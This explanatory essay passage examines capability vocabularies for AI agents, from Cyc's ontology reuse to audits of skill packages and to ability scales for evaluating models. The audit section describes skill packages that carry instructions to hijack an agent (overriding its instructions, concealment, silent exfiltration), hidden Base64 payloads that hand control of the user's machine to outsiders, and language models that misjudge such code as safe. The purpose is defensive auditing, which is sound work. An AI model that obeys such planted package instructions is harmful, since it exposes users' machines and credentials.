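Translation took little effort. To slice Cyc's ontology, the group chose the terms it needed, and a program added the broader classes above them and the other terms their definitions relied on, repeating this until there was nothing left to add. The group therefore didn't have to agree with everything in the ontology, or even read all of it.

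Merging needed more human judgement. One group had created a special class for acts of supporting a terrorist attack. Another had given every action a slot that could record which attack it supported. Both choices were reasonable, but software would not have recognised them as equivalent, so the groups met and chose the slot. Chaudhri and colleagues compare the names of terms to variable names in a computer program, which do not reveal what the variables do.

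For the question "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?", the group reused the upper ontology's class for weapons, its slots for who performed an action and what device they used, and its terms for comparing times. The ontology had no ballistic missiles, so the group added them as a kind of weapon.

The researchers measured reuse as

reuse = needed terms that the earlier ontology already contains / all needed terms

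The study calculated the measure for the finished system against three earlier ontologies. The class statements in the table include, for example, the statement that a ballistic missile is a kind of weapon.

| Earlier ontology | Terms in class statements | Terms in if-then rules | Terms overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms from Cyc | 22% | 29% | 16% |
| The project's own ontology after one year | 18% | 33% | 21% |
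| The project's own ontology just before the final test | 49% | 78% | 62% |

Elsewhere, the SRI report gives higher overall figures for the second and third rows, 35% and 80%, but the order is the same. The difference was even larger for the statements the system used in its answers. Only 8% of them came from Cyc's general terms, compared with 71% from the ontology as it stood just before the final test.

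How much of Cyc the researchers reused varied by subject. Its terms covered everything they needed for time and for paths, such as a pipeline from one place to another. For space, the terms included "borders with" but not "eastern". Cyc also lacked many of the terms they needed for actions and interests. The researchers describe these comparisons as only semiformal because they had not organised their own system by subject.

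General terms may be more useful than the 16% figure implies, because a system about Iran needs many names of places, groups and pipelines that nobody would expect in an upper ontology. The measure also counts a term that appears once the same as one that appears in thousands of statements. Chaudhri and colleagues consider the result encouraging, since the people who wrote the general terms did not have this project in mind. But the group still had to understand and adapt the terms it reused, and then create about five of every six terms itself.

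*Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* (1999) describes an ontology shared by several applications for planning air campaigns. It reports a related problem, the difficulty of making an ontology that suits one use well and also serves several others. Another obstacle, according to Chaudhri and colleagues, is that knowledge engineers prefer their own ways of representing things to other people's, even when the difference adds little to the system.

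### What Cyc's defenders say

Lenat never accepted that language models had made Cyc obsolete. He wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of relying on language models alone. They argue that these models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They propose combining the two approaches and expect that any trustworthy general AI will have to do so.

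This is a good argument for explicit knowledge when someone has to check a conclusion. But a visible chain of reasoning is only as reliable as its assertions, and making the chain visible does not reduce the work of adding missing ones.

Cyc also had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a heart operation. The system was meant to find candidates for clinical studies and explain why it had chosen them. Lucid, which sold the system, was also working with banks. Cycorp now offers products for hospital operations and supply chains.

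These projects are evidence that explicit knowledge can be worth paying for, but they are weaker evidence for a universal ontology. The clinic's system needed new medical knowledge and a new interface beyond what Cyc already had. A smaller ontology built for medicine might have worked as well, but the article doesn't describe a comparison.

Many researchers still want something like Cyc. Chaudhri, who led the SRI reuse studies, was also lead author of the 2025 paper that came out of a workshop where more than 50 people reached an "overwhelming consensus" that AI needs a carefully curated knowledge resource. People who attend such a workshop probably favour the idea already, so their agreement is weak evidence of wider demand. Their reasons are more persuasive. Robot planners need knowledge about the everyday world, which each project now writes for itself, and programs that detect false claims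 need trusted facts to check those claims against.

Supporters of a successor to Cyc blame Cyc's limited adoption partly on its restricted licence, and note that the free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge. They propose a different approach, in which a nonprofit foundation would run an open collection of knowledge modules that engineers could install as easily as any software library. Each module would serve a practical task and record where its knowledge came from and in which contexts it applies. The knowledge could even be written in unambiguous ordinary language. So even these supporters no longer ask everyone to adopt one formal system.

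### How far the comparison with agent vocabularies goes

Cyc was meant to support reasoning about everyday life, which is much harder than listing skills. One false assertion in Cyc could lead to many false conclusions. A directory of agents uses a label such as "translation" mainly to decide which agents to show, so a wrong label affects only searches that involve it. Cyc also needed a huge amount of knowledge before it could learn by reading, which was to be its main benefit, whereas a directory with 50 good labels can be useful on its first day. Cyc's failure to reach general intelligence is therefore no reason to expect a skill list to fail at search.

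The effort Cyc needed for coverage becomes a problem for agent skill lists only if their labels become detailed. A small team can write definitions for OASF's 136 skills, but the list grows quickly if labels also include conditions. If a buyer cares about five conditions, such as the language, subject and length of a document, and each has four possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations per skill. That makes 139,264 for the whole list, more than the roughly 100,000 concepts Cyc had in 1995. A record can list the conditions separately, much as Cyc builds "LiquidForm(nitrogen)", so nobody needs to write a label for each combination, but testing an agent under all of them would still be a great deal of work.

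The need for contexts applies more directly to agents. A label such as "can book flights" is true of an agent only if it has the right tools, so a directory that stores only the label has the same problem as Cyc's original pool. Lenat's rule for moving assertions suggests copying the label together with any assumptions the new setting doesn't share, so that it becomes "can book flights, if it has a browser and a payment card". This works only for conditions that somebody has recorded, and developers may not know which ones matter.

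Reuse of general terms will probably be low for agents too, although the evidence comes from one group's work on one subject. A shared agent vocabulary will probably work best for things nearly every field needs, such as dates, file formats and human languages. Specialists will have to add most of the terms for work such as reading heart scans or checking customs forms. The maintainers of OASF could test this by taking the next hundred agents in a new field, asking experts which labels a buyer would need, and counting how many of those labels already exist.

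In some respects, an agent vocabulary is harder to maintain than Cyc. The everyday facts in Cyc change slowly, whereas agents' abilities can change with every new model. Cyc's staff also had no commercial reason to exaggerate a surgeon's skill, while a developer who labels an agent may gain customers by exaggerating. Cyc's history therefore does not settle whether maintainers can keep up with new abilities, but it suggests that they should not count on the work getting much easier as the vocabulary grows.

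The comparison with Cyc is more favourable to a fixed list for permissions, because applying AgentBound's 18 labels takes no common sense and little reasoning, and an administrator supplies the context by naming a folder or website. The comparison is least relevant to safety claims, because even if Cyc had succeeded, its knowledge of the world would not have shown which dangerous things a particular agent could do.

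### What language models change

Hand entry was Cyc's largest visible expense, and language models can now do much of it. *Development of Ontological Knowledge Bases by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2026) describes using them to build an ontology of users and their circumstances. The models searched the literature for concepts, suggested new classes and relations, wrote the documentation and generated test cases. The paper reports that this greatly reduced manual work, but it is a single case study by the people who built the ontology.

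The CreativityBench database contains 157,427 uses for objects, written with GPT-5.2. At Lenat's 1995 rate of 10,000 entries per person-year, writing them by hand would have taken almost 16 person-years. The real figure is probably lower, because a use for a vacuum-cleaner bag is easier to write than a logical rule about time.

Checking the entries still takes time. At one minute each, 30 million assertions would take 500,000 hours to review, or 250 person-years of 2,000 hours each. That is an eighth of the effort Liu attributes to Cyc, but far more than most projects have the budget for. Reviewers could instead check a sample or use another program to look for contradictions, but they would miss some errors.

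Chaudhri and colleagues propose a similar division of labour in a 2025 workshop paper. Language models would extract concepts, translate text into logic and suggest repairs when the results are inconsistent. People would decide what the knowledge is for and confirm that the formal version means what they intended. For example, a search engine has to distinguish a novel, its screenplay and the film, and track how they are related. A language model can propose a way to organise them, but people still have to decide which differences matter to users.

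The same is true of agent vocabularies. A language model could write a thousand skill definitions in an afternoon, including one for "contract review", but it could not settle whether that skill should cover legal advice. That depends on what buyers, developers and regulators need from the label.

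## Whether declarations match what the software does

A label can have a stable meaning and still describe the software incorrectly. There is no complete record of what an agent can do, so nobody can check its declared abilities against one. Skill packages are easier to check because an auditor can compare a package's description with its code and instructions, as several teams did for thousands of packages in 2026. Their results apply to the packages, not to everything an agent can do after loading one.

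### How the largest audit works

The largest audit covers 49,943 packages from the public OpenClaw registry. Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, use one list of 29 labels for both what a package declares and what it does:

| Category | Labels |
|---|---|
| Network | Web requests; other outgoing connections; incoming connections; download and run a file |
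| Files | Read project files; read sensitive files; read the home folder; write; write sensitive files; list; delete |
| Running code | Run a program; run a shell command; evaluate code; evaluate code assembled at run time |
| Environment | Read one variable; read all variables; read sensitive variables |
| Encoding | Base64; cryptography; compression |
| Credentials | Read; create; transmit |
| Instructions to the agent | Override its instructions; conceal something; change its identity; act silently; send data out |

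Most of these labels resemble AgentBound's permissions, and none describes a skill such as translation. The audit therefore checks the access a package gets or the instructions it gives the agent, not how well it performs its task.

To find the declared set D, a program collects permissions from the structured parts of the package's metadata, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the prose. To find the actual set A, other programs analyse the code, and the language model reads the instructions. The code analysis is most thorough for Python, where it can follow a password from the line that reads it to the line that sends it. The model must quote a passage to support each label, and software discards the label if the quotation isn't in the package. This check removed 5.7% of the labels.

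The audit then compares the two sets:

undeclared = A \ D

unused = D \ A

Each label in either result counts as a deviation.

### One package, step by step

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical package that uploads reports. Following the package's instructions, the agent uses a shell command to run a script. The script reads a report, gets an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service. Suppose the package's description mentions reading the report, uploading it and saving a copy, but the developer never wrote the code that saves the copy.

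| Label | In D | In A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Web requests | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Write files | Yes | No | Unused |
| Run a shell command | No | Yes | Undeclared |
| Read sensitive variables | No | Yes | Undeclared |

This package may be harmless despite its three deviations. The service needs a token, and the missing copy is only a nuisance. If the script sent the report to a thief instead, D and A would be the same, because the labels record a web request but not its destination.

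### What the audit found

The audit found 250,706 deviations, or about five per package. Slightly more than half were undeclared behaviour.

To look for patterns, Wu and colleagues had a language model explain each deviation in a sentence or two, then grouped similar explanations. This produced 137 clusters and left 34.6% of the deviations unclustered, as "noise". Their main result, that 80.0% of packages have a deviation, includes only clustered deviations and counts packages by name. When they included the noise and counted every package separately, the share was 91.0%.

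They then sorted 163,754 of the clustered deviations by apparent cause, using 15 rules and a language model. They attributed 81.1% to oversight by developers and 18.9% to adversarial intent, such as stealing passwords. The oversight figure includes 8,004 ambiguous cases. Without those, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

The rules influenced this split. One rule treats an unused declaration as excess caution or a documentation error unless an earlier rule applies, so most unused declarations automatically count as oversight. If all the adversarial cases were undeclared behaviour, they would make up about 31% of the undeclared behaviour in the clusters. Another rule classifies any deviation involving instructions to the agent as an attempt to hijack it, so the finding that 96% of such deviations were adversarial mostly follows from the rule. The researchers checked samples of the capability labels,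 but not the labels for intent.

Two other audits found far fewer mismatches. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 packages that contain code, and human reviewers confirmed a mismatch in 9.4% of them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools.

The large gap probably comes mainly from what each team counted. He and colleagues counted a package only if its code did something relevant to security that went beyond the description. They put another 24.3% of packages in a separate class because the descriptions were accurate but less detailed than the code, as when "produce a summary report" covers writing a file called report.json. The OpenClaw audit also counts unused declarations, and those in packages with no code at all made up 28.7% of its deviations.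 Its 80% figure is therefore evidence that descriptions are careless, but not that most packages mislead users about anything important.

### What the 29 labels leave out

Wu and colleagues assume that their labels can express every behaviour that matters, but they don't test this. They acknowledge that the audit misses any behaviour outside their list of labels. A package in which the audit finds no deviations may still do something that no label covers.

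The clustering left 34.6% of deviations as noise, which means that many explanations were unlike the others. This does not show that the labels are inadequate, because every deviation had a label before the clustering began, and the same noise could occur with a good vocabulary.

Combinations are better evidence of a gap. The researchers needed four categories beyond the single labels:

| Combination | Deviations | Share classified as adversarial |
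|---|---|---|
| Reads data and sends it out, sometimes after encoding it | 2,042 | 58% |
| Downloads code and runs it | 1,199 | 86% |
| Decodes hidden code and runs it | 299 | 90% |
| Moves data from one file to another without declaring it | 140 | 8% |

Like permissions, these labels don't record whether the data a package reads is the data it sends, so the audit also traces the data's path through the code. The researchers had found the four combinations in an earlier sample and programmed their software to look for them. The counts show how common these combinations are, but not whether there are others.

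Their list of motives was also incomplete. It had 36 categories, but the language model used three others, including one for undisclosed billing by a third party. Seven of the listed categories had no cases. Only 27 deviations fell outside the list, so the effect on the totals was negligible, but they show that a vocabulary can be incomplete even within a single study.

Without a fixed list, though, the sets could not have been compared. The phrase "uses your access token" shares almost no words with the code that reads a token, but a shared label lets software match the two. He et al. tested how much a list helps. Their tool looks for 11 categories of behaviour in code, and a language model then compares the results with the description. On 300 packages, removing the categories cut precision, the share of reported mismatches that were real, from 87.8% to 72.3%.

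They used the list only to decide what to look for, and gave the model the relevant code instead of its label. A label such as "read files" covers reading both a private key and an ordinary data file, which carry very different risks. This compromise is sensible because the list directs the search without limiting what the model can compare.

Labels can also catch dangerous code that a language model wrongly classifies as legitimate. One real package for editing presentations declared only that it read, wrote and listed files. A line in one of its scripts decoded a Base64 string and ran the result, which gave an outside computer control of the user's machine. Two language models classified the package as safe, and the output of one described its code evaluation and encoding as "necessary for its core functionality". A fixed rule about undeclared, high-risk labels and combinations overrode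 both classifications.

In a test on 44 real malicious packages, the full method found 28, while the same language model found 14 when it only read each package. But the full method also included code analysis and the overriding rule, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of the labels.

### Errors on both sides

The audit relies on a language model to read prose for both D and A, and a mistake on either side can create a deviation. Suppose a package has five capabilities and describes them all correctly, but extraction misses each one 10% of the time on each side, independently. The probability that a given capability appears on only one side is

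2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

and the probability that this happens to at least one of the five is

1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63

So the audit would wrongly report a deviation in 63% of packages whose declarations are perfectly accurate. The real figure could be lower, because the same model reads both the declaration and the software and may make the same mistake on each. But even a fairly accurate extractor can make a large share of packages look inconsistent.

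Wu and colleagues had two other language models check 167 label decisions from 69 packages. One upheld 73.7% of them and the other 48.5%. Human annotators were more favourable. Two of them examined 150 deviations and both reached a definite answer on 122, of which between 87.7% and 97.5% had evidence to support the claimed capability. The annotators' results are reassuring about the capabilities the audit reports, but it may miss many others. A panel that included the extracting model estimated that the audit found only 65 to 70% of capabilities.

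The human results are a range because in 12 cases the annotators agreed about what the package did but not about which label applied. For example, an access token stored in an environment variable could fall under "read sensitive variables" or "read credentials". If the software assigned one label to the description and the other to the code, an accurate description would produce two deviations.

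Shi et al. found that a model asked whether a description is consistent with the code may miss subtle problems, while a model asked to find inconsistencies may report too many. Their system asks both ways and uses a third prompt to settle disagreements. He et al. had two people label the descriptions for their list, because a model might infer capabilities that the text never states. On the first 120 packages, the two labellers agreed exactly 90.0% of the time on the 11 broad categories but only 78.3% of the time on the 32 narrower labels. More detailed labels would therefore reduce coarseness but increase disagreement about which label applies.

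### Comparing behaviour instead of labels

A package can have all the right labels and still behave differently from its description. For example, a package may be described as exporting data as JSON by default when its code uses CSV. Both involve writing a file, so comparing labels would not reveal the difference.

Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillConsist*, published in August, compare more detailed records. Each record includes the conditions for a behaviour, the object it affects, its effect and where the evidence is. For the export example, the method works as follows:

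1. A language model separates what the package promises from what it does, and writes records for each. Program analysis adds records from the code.
2. The software links related records into two graphs, one for promises and one for behaviour. One step's result may be the next step's input, for example.
3. Starting from the promise to export JSON, it searches the other graph for the export function and adds connected steps until they account for the whole promise.
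4. It compares the details and reports a conflict between JSON and CSV.
5. It repeats the search in the other direction to find behaviour that the description omits.

One promise can therefore match several steps in the code. The checking software reports that something is missing only after searching every relevant part of the package. When the researchers removed this requirement, false alarms rose from 278 to 5,039.

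They tested the method on 633 packages that people had reviewed. These were the 500 most-downloaded packages on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and 133 from a collection built for research on attacks. Reviewers judged 319 packages inconsistent and 314 consistent, and marked 442 specific problems:

| Problem | Number |
|---|---|
| The package promises something it doesn't do | 218 |
| The promise and the behaviour conflict | 183 |
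| The package does something it doesn't mention | 41 |

Conflicts make up 41% of the problems, and comparing labels would probably miss many of them. Meng and colleagues' method scored an F1 of 87.9% at detecting inconsistent packages, but only 62.5% at identifying the particular problem. An adapted version of the tool by He and colleagues found fewer than 1% of the inconsistent ClawHub packages. That tool looks only for undisclosed behaviour that matters to security, so the result mainly shows how many inconsistencies are of other kinds. Meng and colleagues couldn't compare their method with the OpenClaw audit's method because no public version of the latter was available.

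SkillConsist still uses a partly fixed vocabulary, because every record has the same 30 subfields, although their contents can vary. It also depends heavily on its language model, and with a weaker one it found 57% of the inconsistent ClawHub packages instead of 87%.

### Why earlier app developers made the opposite mistake

Developers chose from a list of permissions on Android, in web browsers and on Amazon's Alexa. According to Pandey and colleagues, the developers' usual mistake was to ask for more than they needed. In the researchers' October study of 6,309 skill packages from two marketplaces, declaring too little was the more common mistake.

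They attribute the difference to enforcement. If the developer of a map app forgets to request access to location, the app fails and the developer soon notices, but an unnecessary request breaks nothing. Skill packages usually aren't held to their declarations in this way. The Agent Skills specification includes an optional field in which a developer can list tools that may run without asking the user. In at least one major agent, tools that aren't on the list can still run if the user confirms them.

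Only 770 of the 6,061 packages with readable metadata used this field. Of those 770 declarations, 59% left out something the package could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and 22% matched; 157 made both kinds of error. Developers tended to omit shell commands and network access, and to list file reading that the package didn't need. The field has no terms for credentials or environment variables, so the researchers excluded them from the comparison.

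The field grants advance approval, so a cautious developer may leave out shell commands to make the user confirm them. Calling these omissions understatement is therefore a little unfair to developers. An unnecessary entry does more harm than a missing one because it removes a confirmation. Still, a reviewer who reads the field as a list of a package's capabilities will often underestimate them.

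The researchers' own figures also come from a language model, which produced 70 different capability labels that they combined into 11 groups. Three of the study's five authors work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it.

The Alexa evidence is less clear than the comparison suggests, because the code of Alexa's voice apps was not public. In *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) collected 199,295 app listings and compared the permissions each app requested with its privacy policy. About 43% of the apps that requested permissions had poor privacy practices, such as failing to explain fully why they needed the data. This doesn't show that the apps requested more permissions than their code used. Some developers also avoided the permission system by having the app ask users for personal information in conversation, so enforcement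 encourages accurate declarations only for data requested through that system.

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes an Android-style list of permissions for skill packages, along with runtime controls. The permission names don't depend on any particular agent's tools. If agents adopted the list, developers would have a reason to declare every permission their packages need, but they might then start requesting more than they need, as Android developers did.

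### Testing an ability before listing it

None of these audits establishes whether a component does its job well. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, propose a registry that tests each declared ability before listing the component. The registry would accept agents, tools, services and skill packages, and the test has four steps:

1. The developer declares an ability with defined inputs and outputs, and chooses a predicate for it from a shared library. A predicate is a rule for checking a result.
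2. The component performs a sample task in a trusted execution environment, a protected system that can prove which program ran.
3. Several verifiers check the result against the predicate.
4. If they agree that it passed, the registry records the proof on a blockchain and lists the ability as verified.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that manages investments and can exchange one digital token for another. A predicate could check that the agent exchanged the right amount at an allowed price but not, at least when the agent registers, whether the exchange was a good investment. Similarly, a predicate for summarization could check length and format, but somebody would have to decide what makes a summary accurate.

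The predicate library is therefore another fixed vocabulary, made up of tests instead of descriptions. If it has no predicate for a new ability, the registry cannot verify that ability until someone writes one. Predicates improve on OASF's skill labels by including a condition for success, so two developers who choose the same predicate have to pass the same check.

One sample task is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing it. That agent would have only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten in a row, but even ten successes would reveal little about how it handles harder tasks. TessIndex would also check the results of paid work before releasing the money, and these checks could give a better estimate of reliability over time if the registry published the failures too.

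The test is designed to catch abilities that a component declares but doesn't have, not to find undeclared behaviour. For example, a package that uploads reports correctly but also sends copies to a thief could pass a test of uploading. Goenka and colleagues also plan security checks, but describe them mainly as tests of the properties a component claims to have. They have not yet evaluated the design, and they leave fake claims and what they call "capability laundering" to future work.

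### From a package to the agent that uses it

A skill package acts through the agent that loads it, with only the files, accounts and tools that agent already has. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half the packages could run shell commands, but recorded only about one in twelve doing so when an agent tried them in an isolated test system. A single trial uses only some of a package's functions, depending partly on the task.

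Even an accurate package declaration can leave out much of what the agent can do. A package for formatting contracts may correctly declare only that it reads and writes files, but an agent that uses it and has an email account can also send the contracts to someone.

An audit of packages can help an administrator decide which ones to install, but they still have to check and test the agent as a whole.

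## Whether evaluation can rest on a fixed set of abilities

An evaluator who tests a whole agent has to choose what to test, because nobody can try every task users might give it. If success on most tasks depended on a few underlying abilities, the evaluator could measure those and estimate how the agent would do on everything else, including tasks that no registry has a label for.

### Eighteen scales

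Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, put this idea into practice for language models. They use 18 scales, each of which measures how much of something a question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more for a great deal:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Language and attention | Finding details in a text; verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
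| Thinking | Learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences; everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer the question.

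Every question gets a rating on every scale. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question could be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers described each level in words, added three sample questions, and had GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a joint rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. The definitions are therefore clear enough for different raters to apply in much the same way, unlike those in OASF's first skill list, which gave two labels the same definition.

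To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use only questions that rate no higher on any other scale. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a curve of roughly this form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the question's demand, k is how steeply success falls as demand rises, and a is the model's ability, the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. If k were 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it would answer about 88% of level 3 questions and 26% of level 5 questions correctly.

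Unlike a benchmark average, this number does not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama averaged 62% on the science questions. Zhou and colleagues estimate that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would pull that average below 40%, but Llama's ability score would still be 4.3.

### How well the scales predict

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is too low. Zhou and colleagues used a more accurate version of this comparison. For each of 15 models, they trained a program to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with two others that used the question's text.

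The table gives the probability that each program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Averaged word embeddings | Language model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the program that used the ratings scored 0.75, and the other two did much worse. This is good evidence that a short, fixed list of abilities can support predictions about new tasks. But a score of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the program still rates the failure as the more likely success one time in four. Its predictions are accurate enough to help choose which agent to try, but not to guarantee that the agent will succeed.

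Accuracy on new benchmarks fell most, by 0.05 to 0.11, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for strong models. Their results also don't show that these 18 scales are the right ones, since 11 broader scales, or only 6 of the specific ones, predicted almost as well.

The scales need more work before they suit agents. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, finds that at least one of 21 models has passed level 5 on every scale. No question in the collection has a rating above 5, so scores above 5 are extrapolations. The questions are also text-only, and the models had no tools.

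Tools can change what a question demands. A demand rating assumes a particular way of solving the problem, and an agent may find another. The post gives the example of a question about the distance between two remote villages, with the necessary figures scattered across several documents. A model that already knows the distance can answer without the careful reading and geometry the question seems to require. A search engine could give an agent the same shortcut.

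### Categories borrowed from human psychology

Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from psychology but left out some standard human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, because they thought these revealed little about AI systems. By contrast, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with a well-educated adult and takes its ten categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Three of those categories cover memory and one covers speed.

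The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a third list, the AI Capability Indicators, in 2025. The list is meant for policymakers and covers robots as well as software.

| | Zhou and colleagues | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scales or categories | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| What gets a rating | Questions and individual models | The state of AI in general | Individual models |
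| Form of the result | A profile with no upper limit | A level from 1 to 5 on each scale | A total out of 100% |
| Includes handling objects | No | Yes | No |

The lists differ because they have different purposes. A minister deciding how to prepare for automation needs to know about robots, while a company choosing a chatbot does not. But the three lists can't all be the one correct way to divide intelligence. A total score can also hide a serious gap. With ten equally weighted categories, a model could reach 60% by scoring 60% in each, or by getting full marks in six and nothing in the other four.

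Categories that describe people well may not describe models. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 language models tasks from human cognitive testing. On its 12 main measures, grouping the tasks into five predefined categories brought no reliable gain. One pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.44 across models but 0.06 across people, so a model's score on one task predicts its score on the other better than a person's does. But the human comparisons were uncertain, and most of the other differences between people and models could be due to chance.

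A related problem is that level 4 in logic may not be as hard as level 4 in history. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to fix this by tying every level to the share of the world's population that would answer questions at that level correctly. Each step up a scale would divide that share by the same factor. But human test results come from particular groups, such as schoolchildren, and the project has to estimate everyone else's results from theirs. The Policy Lab's post describes this extrapolation as too fragile to use for now.

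### What one dominant factor means

Researchers can also look for underlying abilities in the scores themselves, without choosing categories first. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single hidden quantity, or factor, may account for much of the pattern. In the simplest version, with every benchmark's scores adjusted to the same scale,

score of model i on benchmark j = λⱼgᵢ + remainder

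where gᵢ is the model's level on the factor, and λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

Most recent studies find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and a comparison with random data supports up to three factors. On the human tasks in *CogBattery*, the largest component accounted for only 39%. The size of the factor therefore depends heavily on which tests researchers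 include.

A dominant factor need not be an ability. If a school tested all its pupils in reading, sprinting and arithmetic, the three sets of scores would rise together, mostly because older children do better at all three. A factor analysis would find one dominant factor, but it would mainly reflect age. Sprinting and arithmetic would still be different abilities, and among ten-year-olds their scores might hardly be related.

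*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) looked for a similar effect in models, using 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Of the 421 model configurations, 96 had scores on all 12. The first factor explained 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the influence of release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

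Zhu also tested whether one index is enough. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or require a series of actions with tools. They did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, although it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. So one index captures most of the differences between these models but misses some information that helps predict their scores.

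Researchers don't agree on how many factors there are. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three and another found eight, and that the number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Adding new models to the analysis can also change the factors. The scales that Zhou and colleagues use have an advantage here, because one model's ability score does not depend on how other models did.

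A dominant factor would justify ranking models by a single number when a buyer wants a rough idea of which is better. It would not help show that a model lacks a particular ability. Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so a test that every model fails contributes nothing to the factors, and the analysis cannot be used to predict when a later model will pass it.

### When an index and real work disagree

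Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing between the two models for programming therefore could not have seen Fable's lead from the full index.

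Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools. Benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65% on this work, so the index and the real tasks roughly agreed.

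But a model can lead the index without being able to do the job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of the next versions of both models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The index compares models with one another, so a buyer who needs employee-level work can't rely on a high score alone. A yes-or-no label based on Epoch's standard would be accurate, but it would be "no" for all six models and wouldn't help a buyer choose between them.

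These tasks come from one small organisation, so the results may not carry over to other workplaces. With a broader set of tasks, the ranking of models still depends partly on which fields the evaluator includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite doing badly at software engineering, so a set with more software engineering tasks might have had a different winner. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most. They think it is a mistake to choose fields from O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations, because AI affects some parts of the economy far more than others.

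### Letting a model find the categories

Instead of choosing categories in advance, an evaluator can have software invent a wide range of tasks and sort the results afterwards. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model as a "scientist" to study another, the "subject":

1. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with a few trivial ones.
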